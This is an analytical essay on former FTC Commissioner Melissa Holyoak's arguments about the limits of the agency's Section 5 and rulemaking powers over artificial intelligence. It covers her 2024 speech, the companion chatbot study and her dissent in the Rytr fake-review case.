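# Melissa Holyoak on the limits of FTC power over artificial intelligence

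## Holyoak, the FTC and the powers in dispute

Melissa Holyoak is an American lawyer who sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as a Republican from March 2024 to November 2025. The FTC enforces US consumer protection and antitrust law. During her term Congress had given it no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI), so its authority over AI depended on how far its older, broadly worded powers reached. Holyoak argued in speeches and written statements that the Commission under Lina Khan, its chair from June 2021 to January 2025, had stretched those powers too far. She believed the FTC should have evidence of harm before it regulates AI, and that acting without it would slow innovation, keep out new firms and help foreign rivals of the United States. She also described AI conduct that she wanted the agency to act against.

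Holyoak led the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, a public interest law firm in Washington, and then served as Solicitor General in the Utah Attorney General's Office before joining the FTC. President Biden, a Democrat, nominated Holyoak, a Republican, in July 2023; no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to one party, according to Antitrust Law Developments' *Civil Government Enforcement*. She took office on 25 March 2024, about a week before Andrew Ferguson, and the two Republicans were in the minority until January 2025, when President Trump made Ferguson chairman and their side took control. She left on 17 November 2025 because Attorney General Pam Bondi had appointed her interim US Attorney for Utah, the chief federal prosecutor there (FTC, 2025). Trump had already fired the two Democratic commissioners, so her exit left only Ferguson and Mark Meador, according to Bloomberg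 Government's *FTC's Holyoak Departs to Become Interim US Attorney in Utah* (2025). The Senate confirmed her in the Utah post on 18 May 2026, and she took the oath ten days later, according to *Melissa Holyoak Sworn in as United States Attorney* (2026) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Utah. She still held the post on 21 October 2026, when the same office named her as a speaker in a *Media Advisory* (2026).

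A commissioner's speech does not bind the FTC or anyone else. The Commission acts by vote, and a dissent or concurrence only explains one member's vote. Holyoak's main speech on the subject, *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI* (2024), opens with the usual disclaimer that the views are her own and not necessarily those of the Commission or any other commissioner.

### Deception and unfairness

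Most of the dispute concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress added the second phrase in 1938 so that the FTC could protect consumers directly as well as through antitrust cases.

Deception is the simpler charge. The FTC (2025) defines it as a statement, omission or practice that would probably mislead a consumer who behaves reasonably and is "material", meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC does not have to show that the deception did more harm than good. Howard Beales, who directed the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection in the early 2000s, describes deception as a shortcut that omits this comparison because false claims so rarely have benefits.

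The FTC can prove unfairness without showing that a company made a false statement, but it must establish more than it would to prove deception. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), the Commission may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

An injury can be substantial if it harms a few people badly or many people slightly. Beales gives the example of Orkin, a pest control company that promised customers lifetime termite protection at a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost about seven dollars a year, but the company took in more than $7.5 million. Emotional distress is ordinarily not enough. The words "or is likely to cause" allow the FTC to act before anyone is harmed, though the statute does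 not define how likely the harm must be. This wording matters a great deal for AI products, because a regulator may be considering a risk that has not yet harmed anyone.

The condition that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury protects their choices, including unwise ones. Beales says that fast food and fast cars arguably do more harm than good, but people who buy them know what they are getting, and any ban should come from Congress. Consumers cannot avoid a danger they don't know about. In a case against International Harvester, a tractor maker, the FTC found that owners had no way to learn that fuel could erupt from the tank. Fewer than 0.001 percent of them had accidents, but the injuries were serious and a warning would have cost the company next to nothing, so the failure to warn was unfair. The Commission rejected the deception charge in the same case because it held that such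 a small risk called for a comparison of costs and benefits, which is not part of deception law.

Suppose a budgeting app uses an AI system to move customers' money between accounts in time for their bills, and the company says nothing misleading about it. A flaw in the system's forecasts leaves 100,000 customers overdrawn once a year, costing them $10 each. The total of $1 million a year is a substantial injury, even though no single customer loses much. If the app moves the money overnight without asking, customers cannot avoid the charge. If it shows them each transfer a day ahead and lets them cancel it, many can avoid the charge, and the FTC's case becomes much weaker.

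The FTC must still weigh the harm against the benefits. Suppose the transfers also save customers $4 million a year in late fees. If nobody knows how to build the feature without the flaw, the app does more good than harm and the practice is lawful. If the company could repair the forecasts for $50,000, the savings do not depend on the flaw, and the FTC could treat the failure to repair them as the unfair practice. If the company had advertised that its app never causes an overdraft, the FTC could have charged it with deception without considering the $4 million in savings.

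Section 45(n) also bars the Commission from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair, though it may consider established public policies as evidence. That limit comes from the agency's history, which also involves its power to write rules.

### Orders, rules and studies

The FTC can enforce Section 5 one company at a time. It may bring a complaint before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the full Commission and then to a federal court of appeals, or it may ask a federal court for an injunction. A company that prefers to settle can sign a consent order, accepting binding terms without admitting liability. It also gives up its right to judicial review, so no court tests whether the FTC read Section 5 correctly. The public has thirty days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final, and a company that later breaks it faces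 civil penalties. The FTC can also seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do what it has condemned in a contested case, but Congress excluded consent orders from that power.

The FTC generally has to use Section 18 of the FTC Act, section 57a of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, to make rules on unfair or deceptive practices that bind a whole industry. The procedure is deliberately slow. The Commission first publishes an advance notice describing the problem and the options, and sends it to the responsible congressional committees. It then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking with the exact text of the rule, takes written comments, and holds an informal hearing where interested parties may cross-examine witnesses on disputed material facts. The final rule needs a statement on its economic effects, and a court can strike it down if substantial evidence does not support it. Companies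 that knowingly violate the rule owe civil penalties.

The FTC may propose such a rule only where it has "reason to believe" that the unfair or deceptive practices are "prevalent". It can establish this if it has already issued cease and desist orders about them or if other information indicates "a widespread pattern". Unlike the penalty provision, the clause on cease and desist orders has no exception for settlements, so on its face a series of consent orders can help support a rule. The prevalence requirement applies to the proposed rule but not to the advance notice, which the FTC can publish while it is still investigating whether a problem is widespread.

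Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer written questions about their business. It can do this for a general study, without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. A company that ignores an order can face a penalty for each day of delay. The study itself imposes no other duties, but its findings can later lead to cases or rules.

### The history of the unfairness power

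For its first decades the FTC made little use of the word "unfair". In 1964 it set out three criteria in a rule on cigarettes: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. In 1972 the Supreme Court mentioned the list with apparent approval, and the Commission took this to mean that any one of the criteria was enough to make a practice unfair. According to Beales, it then began a series of rulemakings that often had no empirical basis and did not have to consider the cost to consumers.

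The best-known proceeding began in 1978 and concerned television advertising to children. Tracy Westen, who ran it, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand what a commercial is for. It also proposed to ban advertisements for highly sugared products that cause tooth decay to children aged roughly eight to eleven. The *Washington Post* accepted the goal in an editorial but called the plan "a preposterous intervention that would turn the agency into a great national nanny". Michael Pertschuk (1981), who chaired the FTC when it made the proposal, later quoted the passage in a lecture and said it had been politically wounding because it came from a liberal newspaper rather than from the broadcasting trade.

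Congress at one point refused to fund the FTC, which shut down for several days. A 1980 provision still bars the agency from issuing the children's advertising rule, or a substantially similar one, on grounds of unfairness. Congress did not formally reauthorize the agency for fourteen years. Meanwhile, the Commission dropped the "immoral" criterion and, in a December 1980 policy statement, made consumer injury the center of the unfairness test. Congress wrote that test into law as section 45(n) in 1994, along with the limit on public policy.

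Holyoak quotes Beales's account of these events in a footnote to her 2024 speech, as a warning of what Congress may do to an agency it no longer trusts. The legal scholar Luke Herrine disputes the usual story in *The Folklore of Unfairness* (2021), where he argues that the initiatives of the 1970s were quite popular and that the backlash came from well-organized businesses whose profits they threatened. In his view, the economists and lawyers who took over the FTC after 1980 narrowed the power, rather than the 1980 statement by itself, and the main limit on it since then has been what regulators believe. In both accounts Congress punished the agency, so Holyoak's warning holds either way. The accounts differ on whether the FTC deserved it, and Herrine's gives a future Commission less reason to feel ashamed of the 1970s. Under either account, any commissioner now has to satisfy section 45(n).

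Beales wanted the FTC to use its unfairness power more, provided that it weighed a practice's harms against its benefits. After 1994, he writes, the agency grew so wary of the power that it sometimes twisted deception law to cover conduct that was plainly harmful but involved no false claim.

### What the FTC did about AI under Khan

In August 2022 the FTC published an advance notice titled *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022). The FTC asked how common harmful data practices were and whether new rules should govern how companies collect, analyze, use and sell consumer data, including much of what they feed into AI systems. No proposed rule followed. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) mentions the project only in a footnote listing FTC rules and proposals that members of the public had mentioned in comments on deregulation.

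On 1 March 2024, a few weeks before Holyoak arrived, the FTC published a binding final rule against posing as a government agency or a business. On the same day it proposed two additions. The first would have banned the impersonation of individuals, a kind of fraud that the FTC said AI-generated deepfakes threatened to "turbocharge". The second would have made suppliers liable for providing goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that someone would use them for illegal impersonation. This second proposal rested on the theory of "means and instrumentalities", under which a firm breaks Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive consumers. The trade publication Legal Dive pointed out that it could apply to companies that make AI tools.

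The Commission maintained that the supplier provision would not change what was legal or add compliance costs, because Section 5 already prohibited the conduct. Industry groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed this. Comments summarized by the FTC in the Federal Register (2024) included objections that companies would have to police the misuse of their products and would hold back useful tools that a fraudster might abuse. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, said the record contained no incident of a supplier passing on a false statement. The FTC had already left a version of the provision out of the final rule for further study. In December 2024, while Khan was still chair, it decided not to proceed with it "at this time". It scheduled a hearing on the impersonation of individuals for 17 January 2025, three days before the change of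 administration, and its 2026 priorities do not mention that proposal.

In September 2024 the FTC announced five enforcement cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Four concerned companies' claims about their own AI products or AI-based money-making schemes, a common type of deception case. The fifth was against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, over false reviews that its users might write. Rytr accepted a consent order, which the FTC set aside in December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

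The agency also used Section 6(b) in January 2024 to order five companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, to supply information on partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. Its staff published a report a year later. In July 2024, with Holyoak concurring, the agency sent Section 6(b) orders to firms that help sellers set individual prices from consumer data. On 17 January 2025 it released findings that retailers "frequently use" personal information in this way, and invited public comment. Ferguson closed the comment period less than a week later, as Retail Brew reported in *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers' surveillance pricing* (2025).

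Of these measures, only the rule on government and business impersonation was binding on a whole market, and it covers forged letterheads as well as cloned voices. The rest were proposals, studies and orders against particular companies. The Commission has since moved further away from rules on AI. In its 2026 priorities, it criticized "overactive rulemaking by the previous administration" and said it was rescinding a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, which it said deterred innovation. In January 2026, two months after Holyoak left, the head of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the rules it was preparing.

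## The September 2024 speech: evidence before rules

Holyoak gave her main speech on AI on 17 September 2024, six months into her term, at a New York conference of the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body. Most of the speech is about privacy, and AI comes last. Her argument about AI builds on her earlier complaints that the FTC under Khan had exceeded its authority and preferred slogans to evidence.

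### Where she thought the FTC had gone too far

Holyoak began with the Health Breach Notification Rule, which the Commission amended in April 2024. The underlying statute concerns breaches of identifiable health information in "personal health records". She thought protecting health data was a laudable aim, but she dissented because the new wording had no limit. As written, she argued, it covered gas stations, convenience stores and any retailer that sold Advil, vitamins or maternity clothes.

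She also objected to how the FTC was collecting civil penalties. To seek them from a company for conduct it condemned in someone else's case, the FTC must show that the company had "actual knowledge" that the conduct was unlawful. To establish that knowledge, the FTC mailed companies stock notices briefly describing past decisions, some from the 1940s. It sent one batch, about money-making claims, to more than 1,100 businesses. In some settlements, such a notice was the only evidence of knowledge, even though it described conduct unlike the recipient's own. Holyoak called this "backdoor rulemaking" because the FTC was using the notices in place of a rule it had never written.

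Her last example was rulemaking under Section 18 that ignored the prevalence requirement. Holyoak stressed that a practice has to be unfair or deceptive as well as common. The FTC could not justify a rule on algorithmic pricing just because most online shops used it. It would need grounds to think that shops commonly used it in a way that misled customers or failed the unfairness test. She called the requirement "a bulwark against premature regulation". She did not name a rule that had failed to meet it, and the 2022 notice on commercial surveillance did not have to, so for AI this complaint was mostly a warning about future rules.

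Holyoak gave three reasons for the FTC to stay within the limits Congress set. First, the Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, and courts will stop an agency that takes it. Second, an agency that departs from the balance Congress struck is more likely to make mistakes. Third, Congress may stop trusting the agency, and the FTC could then lose funding or fail to get new powers, such as the authority to recover money in federal court from companies that violate Section 5 for the first time.

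Holyoak's argument about AI uses both the constitutional reason and the practical one, which are independent. Even with excellent evidence, the FTC would not have a power that Congress had withheld, and a badly informed rule would still be a bad one if Congress had clearly authorized the agency to make it.

### The argument about AI

In the privacy part of the speech, Holyoak used a thought experiment to show how she expected rules to go wrong. Suppose a law lets companies collect only the data reasonably necessary for their service. A free fashion blog does not need personal data to write about clothes, but its owner can make the data necessary by describing the service as a blog that is free because it carries targeted advertising. If the owner adds the sale of data to brokers to the description, the law permits almost anything, and consumers may bear the legal costs through higher prices.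 Many useful products come from analyzing large amounts of data gathered over years, and a rule strict enough to close this loophole might prevent some of them.

Holyoak accepted that concerns about AI were real, and mentioned fraud, the treatment of workers and the position of people who do creative work for a living. She thought the FTC should be at the forefront of addressing such harms where the law allowed, and said she understood the appeal of "guardrails" and "rules of the road". But she objected that a regulator that acts without understanding a problem, and without rigorous evidence of it, will probably reduce innovation and hurt the consumers it means to protect.

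To Holyoak, a handful of alarming cases was not rigorous evidence. She warned against "salience bias", the assumption that a few highly visible problems indicate a larger one. Someone who follows the news, for example, will overestimate how often voice-cloning software does harm, because scams that use it get reported and its thousands of harmless uses don't.

Even good evidence would not settle who should write the rules. On that question, Holyoak said that "the Commission is not Congress". If Congress gave the FTC authority to implement defined AI rules, she said, she would "vigorously enforce that law". Until then, she argued, the agency should study the market, bring cases against particular companies and tell legislators what it learned.

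That promise separates her from people who oppose AI regulation as such. It also shows that she could have applied her practical argument to Congress, which can misread a few vivid cases as easily as an agency can. Holyoak also held the two sides to different standards of proof. She wanted rigorous evidence before the FTC made rules, but she did not point to any AI rule that had reduced innovation or harmed consumers. Her claim that early rules tend to be wrong is plausible, but it rests on analogy and general reasoning.

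### What she wanted the FTC to do

Holyoak proposed four kinds of work on AI. One was for the FTC to keep fighting fraud that AI makes more effective. She praised the agency's Voice Cloning Challenge, which offered a prize for ways to counter the misuse of cloned voices. Criminals use these voices to pose as someone the victim trusts. Some winners used AI themselves, for instance to tell a real voice from a synthetic one. She pointed out that voice cloning also helps people who have lost their voices to illness or accidents, which is a reason to go after the fraudster rather than the technology.

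Holyoak argued that the FTC should also stop companies from deceiving people about AI. That summer she had voted for an amended complaint against FBA Machine, a business that promised huge earnings to people who invested in "AI-powered" online stores. According to the FTC, its customers lost money and went into debt. Holyoak said such cases also help honest AI companies, because consumers who have been cheated once will distrust legitimate AI products.

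Holyoak also proposed that the FTC use 6(b) studies, workshops and enforcement to examine how companies develop and use AI, and whether they comply with the laws the agency enforces. Her other proposal was that it consider competition and consumer protection together, looking carefully at whether dominant firms were becoming more dominant by concentrating AI tools and the data needed to build them.

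### Discrimination by algorithm

Footnotes to the AI part of the speech twice cite a case about a car dealer. In August 2024 the FTC and the state of Arizona accused Coulter Motor Company of advertising false prices, adding charges that customers had not agreed to, and charging Latino customers more than white ones. Holyoak supported bringing the last accusation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. In *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) opposed a separate count that called the same conduct "unfair discrimination" under Section 5.

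The disagreement matters for AI because the credit law covers only credit, while Section 5 covers most of the economy. In 2020 Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, urged the FTC to use its unfairness power against "discriminatory algorithms". Suppose a store's pricing software learns from past sales and charges more in mostly Black neighborhoods. Nobody intended this, so a case would have to rely on "disparate impact", the theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effect on a protected group. If the store offers no credit, the FTC could sue only under Section 5.

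Holyoak argued that Congress had never given the FTC the power to treat discrimination as an unfair practice under Section 5. Antidiscrimination laws explicitly forbid discrimination, name the groups they protect and specify a setting such as housing or employment, and Section 5 does none of these things. In 2023 a federal court in Texas had rejected a similar claim by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose unfairness statute uses nearly the same words. She also noted that the FTC had raised the theory only in consent orders, where no court would examine it.

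In *Joint Statement*, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) replied by applying the unfairness test. Latino customers had paid nearly $1,200 more than comparable white customers, and they asked whether Holyoak thought this injury was insubstantial, avoidable by the customers, or outweighed by some benefit. They also said that the same act can break two laws.

Holyoak had no good answer on the facts, but the majority needed the statute to say that every practice that meets the test is unfair. Section 45(n) says only that the FTC may not call a practice unfair unless it meets the test. In a footnote, she made the stronger point that the "practice" in such a case is the neutral policy, so the FTC has to assess that policy and not just the gap in prices. For the store's software, this would mean counting the customers who pay less because of it. Such cases would become harder to win, though I see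 nothing in her point that would put all of them outside Section 5.

No court has ruled on the theory, because Coulter settled. The FTC abandoned it on 7 August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* draws on Holyoak's dissent but goes further than her vote. It also gives up disparate-impact claims under the credit law, a count she had supported while doubting whether the law allowed it. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, objects that most algorithmic models are not designed to discriminate, which makes disparate-impact liability more important as AI spreads. Under the policy, the FTC can still act against intentional discrimination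 in lending, but it would not sue over the store's pricing software. The statement does not bind the FTC, so a later Commission could drop it and bring such a case without a new law. A court might then decide whether Section 5 allows it.

### The cost of waiting

In a May 2023 guest essay for the *New York Times*, Khan had explained why she wanted to act early. She compared AI with the rise of the large internet platforms in the 2000s. She argued that policy choices then let a few companies gain power over important services and lock in business models that sacrificed people's privacy. She wanted enforcers to keep that from happening again, largely by using existing laws.

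Khan and Holyoak were closer on that last point than their rhetoric suggests. Both wanted the FTC to apply existing law to AI, and both worried about dominant firms. They differed over which mistake would be harder to undo. Holyoak feared rules that only large companies could afford to follow, while Khan feared harmful business models that would be too entrenched to remove by the time regulators understood them. In her speech, Holyoak described the risks of acting too soon but said little about the harm that could result from waiting.

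The prevalence requirement is a serious problem for Holyoak's position, because a practice may have hurt many people by the time it is widespread. Waiting for evidence makes most sense when the evidence could change the decision and the harm in the meantime is small or reversible. Some injuries are permanent, unlike the loss from a misleading subscription, which a company can refund.

The FTC could partly avoid the prevalence requirement for rules by bringing individual cases, since the unfairness test has no such requirement. Holyoak's position would allow a case against an AI company over a rare but serious danger, like the one in International Harvester. But the case would have to concern a particular product, and the FTC would need to know enough about that product to prove its case.

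### The companion chatbot study

Holyoak wanted to use 6(b) studies to address the lack of knowledge. One subject she cared about was the safety of young people online. In the 2024 speech she said that children and young teens often lack the judgment to protect themselves online. She also supported the FTC's action against NGL, an anonymous messaging app that sent teenagers fake, provocative messages to sell them subscriptions. In 2025 she encouraged the Commission to study AI companion chatbots, which imitate human conversation and relationships, and their effects on young people's friendships and mental health, and the Commission opened a 6(b) study.

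On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced orders asking Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how much time each age group spends with their chatbots, how common sexual conversations with minors are, and what the companies do to measure and reduce harm. The commission voted 3–0, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, cited press reports of alarming exchanges between chatbots and young users, and reports that employees had warned their companies about inadequate protection.

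These questions fit her worry about salience bias. A regulator cannot learn from news reports what share of conversations go wrong, but might learn it from the companies' records. It is harder to learn from those records whether chatbots worsen young people's mental health, because teenagers who are already lonely or depressed may use chatbots more.

*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) opened with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, before the study began. He had held long conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, but by late 2026 the FTC had not published a report on the study. Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that data were arriving and that he expected to publish "sometime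 next year". He said such studies usually take about five years, although the FTC's study of AI partnerships took only one.

By June 2026, at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, and families and vulnerable adults had filed lawsuits that included at least 20 wrongful death cases, MLex reported. Some of the new proposals may be as poorly aimed as Holyoak feared. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose argued that many copied ineffective ideas from social media regulation, and recommended parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The FTC's findings might have helped states choose between these approaches, but several states acted without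 waiting for them.

Holyoak's argument does not explain all of this delay. She had listed targeted enforcement as one way for the FTC to learn about AI, but Ferguson told MLex, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." The agency has since become less willing to wait. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation in the summer, well before the chatbot report was due.

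### The same conference a year later

Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, spoke at the National Advertising Division's conference on 17 September 2025, exactly a year after Holyoak. The two had co-written a law review article about Adam Smith and the future of the FTC. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025) kept the core of Holyoak's position that the FTC should enforce the laws Congress had passed, base its decisions on economic evidence and pursue fraud and deception involving AI. He said the agency had closed all the AI-related rulemakings begun under Biden, including the one on commercial surveillance.

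His examples were the kind of case she had asked for. Workado had claimed that its tool detected AI-written text with nearly 99 percent accuracy, but the tool did no better than a coin flip. The FTC had also sued Air AI, which allegedly promised business owners large profits from software that would replace their customer service staff.

Mufarrige left out Holyoak's concern that dominant firms might concentrate AI tools and data. Holyoak had said she understood the appeal of rules of the road for AI, but he attributed such proposals to "anti-innovation critics" and cited a 2024 speech by Khan as an example. He also emphasized American leadership in AI, which Holyoak's 2024 speech had not mentioned.

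He also promised that the FTC would not engage in "backdoor-legislating through settlement, blog post, or policy statement". In July 2026 the agency asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). According to Free Press, the proposal would treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI answers as deceptive. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, called it "a spurious use of Section 5", much the same objection Holyoak had made to the Khan-era FTC. By her standard, the agency would need evidence, which a policy statement cannot supply, that such answers mislead consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

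## The Rytr case: is the maker of an AI tool liable for its misuse?

Eight days after her speech to the advertising industry, Holyoak had to vote on a case that tested the speech's argument. On 25 September 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to charge Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, with violating Section 5. The FTC argued that Rytr broke the law by selling a tool that made fake reviews very easy to produce. It did not accuse Rytr of lying to its customers or of posting fake reviews. In *A New Season at the FTC*, Holyoak (2025) called the settlement with Rytr "emblematic" of the Khan-era FTC's approach to AI.

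### What Rytr sold

Rytr's assistant had 43 "use cases", including emails, blogs and story plots. Anyone could try all of them free up to a monthly limit, or pay $29 a month for unlimited output. From April 2021, one of the use cases was "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a language, a tone such as "critical" or "convincing" and a level of creativity, typed a few words, and received up to three versions of a review.

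The FTC's *Complaint* gives examples of the tool adding details that users had not supplied. When one user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review in which a delighted owner said the dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. When another entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", it produced a review that began "I am a roofer by trade" and claimed more than two years as a customer.

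The FTC charged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means and instrumentalities to deceive consumers. It also charged that offering the tool was an unfair practice, because the tool would probably flood the market with fake reviews that shoppers could not recognize. The FTC said the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

Rytr settled, and it had already dropped the review tool when the FTC announced the case. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final on 16 December 2024, barred the company for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to" or advertised for generating reviews or testimonials.

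### What the numbers can prove

According to the FTC, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. Presumably each larger group includes the smaller ones, in which case the 630 subscribers generated at least about 380,000 reviews (240,000 from the top 24, 90,000 from the next 90 and 51,600 from the other 516). The FTC also described one subscriber who generated over 83,000 reviews for moving and packing services, and another who generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone. If those two are among the top 24, the minimum rises to about 484,000.

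The handbag subscriber generated a review every 68 seconds, day and night, for a month. Nobody buys that many handbags or has time to correct that many drafts, so the reviews cannot have been honest accounts of the subscriber's own purchases. Holyoak pointed out that a user with 100 drafts might have written them over several years, which is a fair point about many of the 630 users but doesn't apply to this subscriber.

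The numbers do not show that anyone posted a review, and the FTC did not allege that anyone had. They may include versions that users threw away, since the tool offered up to three at a time. The FTC also never said how many people used the tool, so the activity of the heaviest users cannot show that it had almost no legitimate use. Thousands of others may have used it once or twice to write about something they had bought.

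### Injury and benefits

Holyoak's main objection, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), was that the FTC had not met the unfairness test. "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm," she wrote. She thought that if the tool was likely to injure consumers, the FTC should have been able to point to at least one false review that had reached them. This inference is reasonable because the tool had been available for about three years and the FTC had the text of some drafts, so it could have searched review sites for matching sentences. The complaint does not mention such a search.

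But the test includes the words "likely to cause", so the FTC did not have to wait for a posted review, as Consumer Reports (2024), a nonprofit that tests products, argued in a comment supporting the order. A person who generates 83,000 reviews of moving services probably means to publish some of them. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". For the heaviest users, she and the majority disagreed only about whether the FTC could infer that they had posted the reviews or would do so. A judge might have let the case go ahead on that inference, but the FTC would have needed better evidence to win at trial.

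Holyoak put more emphasis on the benefits, which she said the FTC had failed to weigh. A drafting tool saves time and might lead people to post reviews they would not otherwise write, which helps other shoppers and honest businesses. She argued that even a wrong detail in a draft could be useful. Someone reviewing the dog shampoo might read that shedding had gone down, remember that their dog was shedding more, and correct the review. Without the draft, they might not have mentioned shedding at all.

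Consumer Reports thought this kind of use very unlikely. An honest user would have to replace most of the invented details with real ones, and so would have little reason to start with the draft. Rytr had advertised reviews in "four easy steps", which did not include editing. Truth in Advertising, another consumer group, added in its *TINA Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) that a product name alone was enough to produce a detailed review. However, Consumer Reports overstated its case when it said that customers could not add their own details. The form accepted keywords and phrases, so the dog owner could have typed "smells good, sheds more".

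Neither side had evidence of how often people used the tool honestly. That favors Holyoak, because the FTC has to show that the benefits do not outweigh the harm. But her example shows only that the tool could have some benefit. If subscribers posted even a tenth of the 484,000 reviews, a few more accurate reviews of dog shampoo would not make up for them.

Her dissent also does not rebut a narrower charge the FTC could have brought. Consumer Reports argued that Rytr should have limited how many reviews one user could generate, at least for the same product, and watched for abuse. A limit of 20 reviews a month would have stopped the handbag subscriber without affecting the dog owner. The FTC could have treated the lack of a limit as the unfair practice. That would have preserved nearly all the benefits Holyoak described. Its complaint mentioned that Rytr set no limit, but condemned the whole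 review tool.

Consumer Reports cited a precedent for this approach. The FTC had successfully sued Qchex, a website that let customers create checks on any bank account without confirming that they controlled the account. The court found the missing safeguards unfair even though the customers committed the fraud. But the FTC's case against Qchex was stronger than its case against Rytr, because fraudsters had used the checks.

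### Whether Rytr deceived anyone

The means and instrumentalities theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case. Winsted sold clothing falsely labeled as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothing knew the truth. The Court still held Winsted responsible, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. Courts later applied the theory to makers of punchboards, which stores used to run illegal lotteries.

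Holyoak argued that a company is liable under this theory only for a misrepresentation of its own, and she quoted a securities case in support. Rytr's users chose a review's tone, whether it would be favorable, and whether to post it. She also distinguished Rytr from the punchboard makers, whose product was designed mainly for lotteries. She considered Rytr's product a "neutral drafting tool".

Her first argument is weaker than it looks. Rytr's software made up the claim that the user looking for a roof inspection was a roofer. As with the wool labels, the false words came from the supplier, and under *Winsted* a supplier can be liable even if its immediate customer knows they are false. But Winsted's labels reached shoppers as the company had written them, whereas a Rytr user could correct or delete a draft. The lack of evidence that users posted the drafts therefore weakens this charge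 too. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* called the charge unusual because the FTC normally also alleges that somebody used the product to deceive consumers.

Ferguson addressed this charge in a separate dissent and left unfairness to Holyoak, and each joined the other's statement. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the FTC's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. In his view, the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. He compared the case with the Supreme Court's *Sony* decision, which protected the makers of video recorders even though some people used them to infringe copyright. He also raised a free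 speech objection, absent from Holyoak's own statement, that the FTC was punishing a company for a product that helps people write.

The pencil comparison is flawed because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, invented details such as two years of roofing work. But Ferguson's knowledge requirement gives the FTC a clearer way to decide such cases than Holyoak's test. Ferguson also conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use.

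Consumer Reports replied that Rytr met even Ferguson's standard, because its records showed customers generating thousands of reviews for the same products. Anyone who looked at those records would have had reason to suspect fraud. The FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had looked, or that anyone had complained to the company. If only actual knowledge counted, companies would have an incentive not to check how customers use their products. The words "reason to know" reduce that incentive if the FTC and the courts apply them to warning signs in a company's own records.

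Holyoak thought toolmakers should sometimes be liable. In January 2025 she discussed the case in public with Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner who had voted for it. Both generally agreed that the developer of a general-purpose AI tool should not be liable for misuse it neither knew about nor took part in, according to Wiley Connect's *CES 2025* (2025). They disagreed about how much knowledge or involvement should make a developer liable. Holyoak contrasted Rytr with Sitejabber, whose settlement she had supported because its tool was allegedly designed to generate deceptive reviews.

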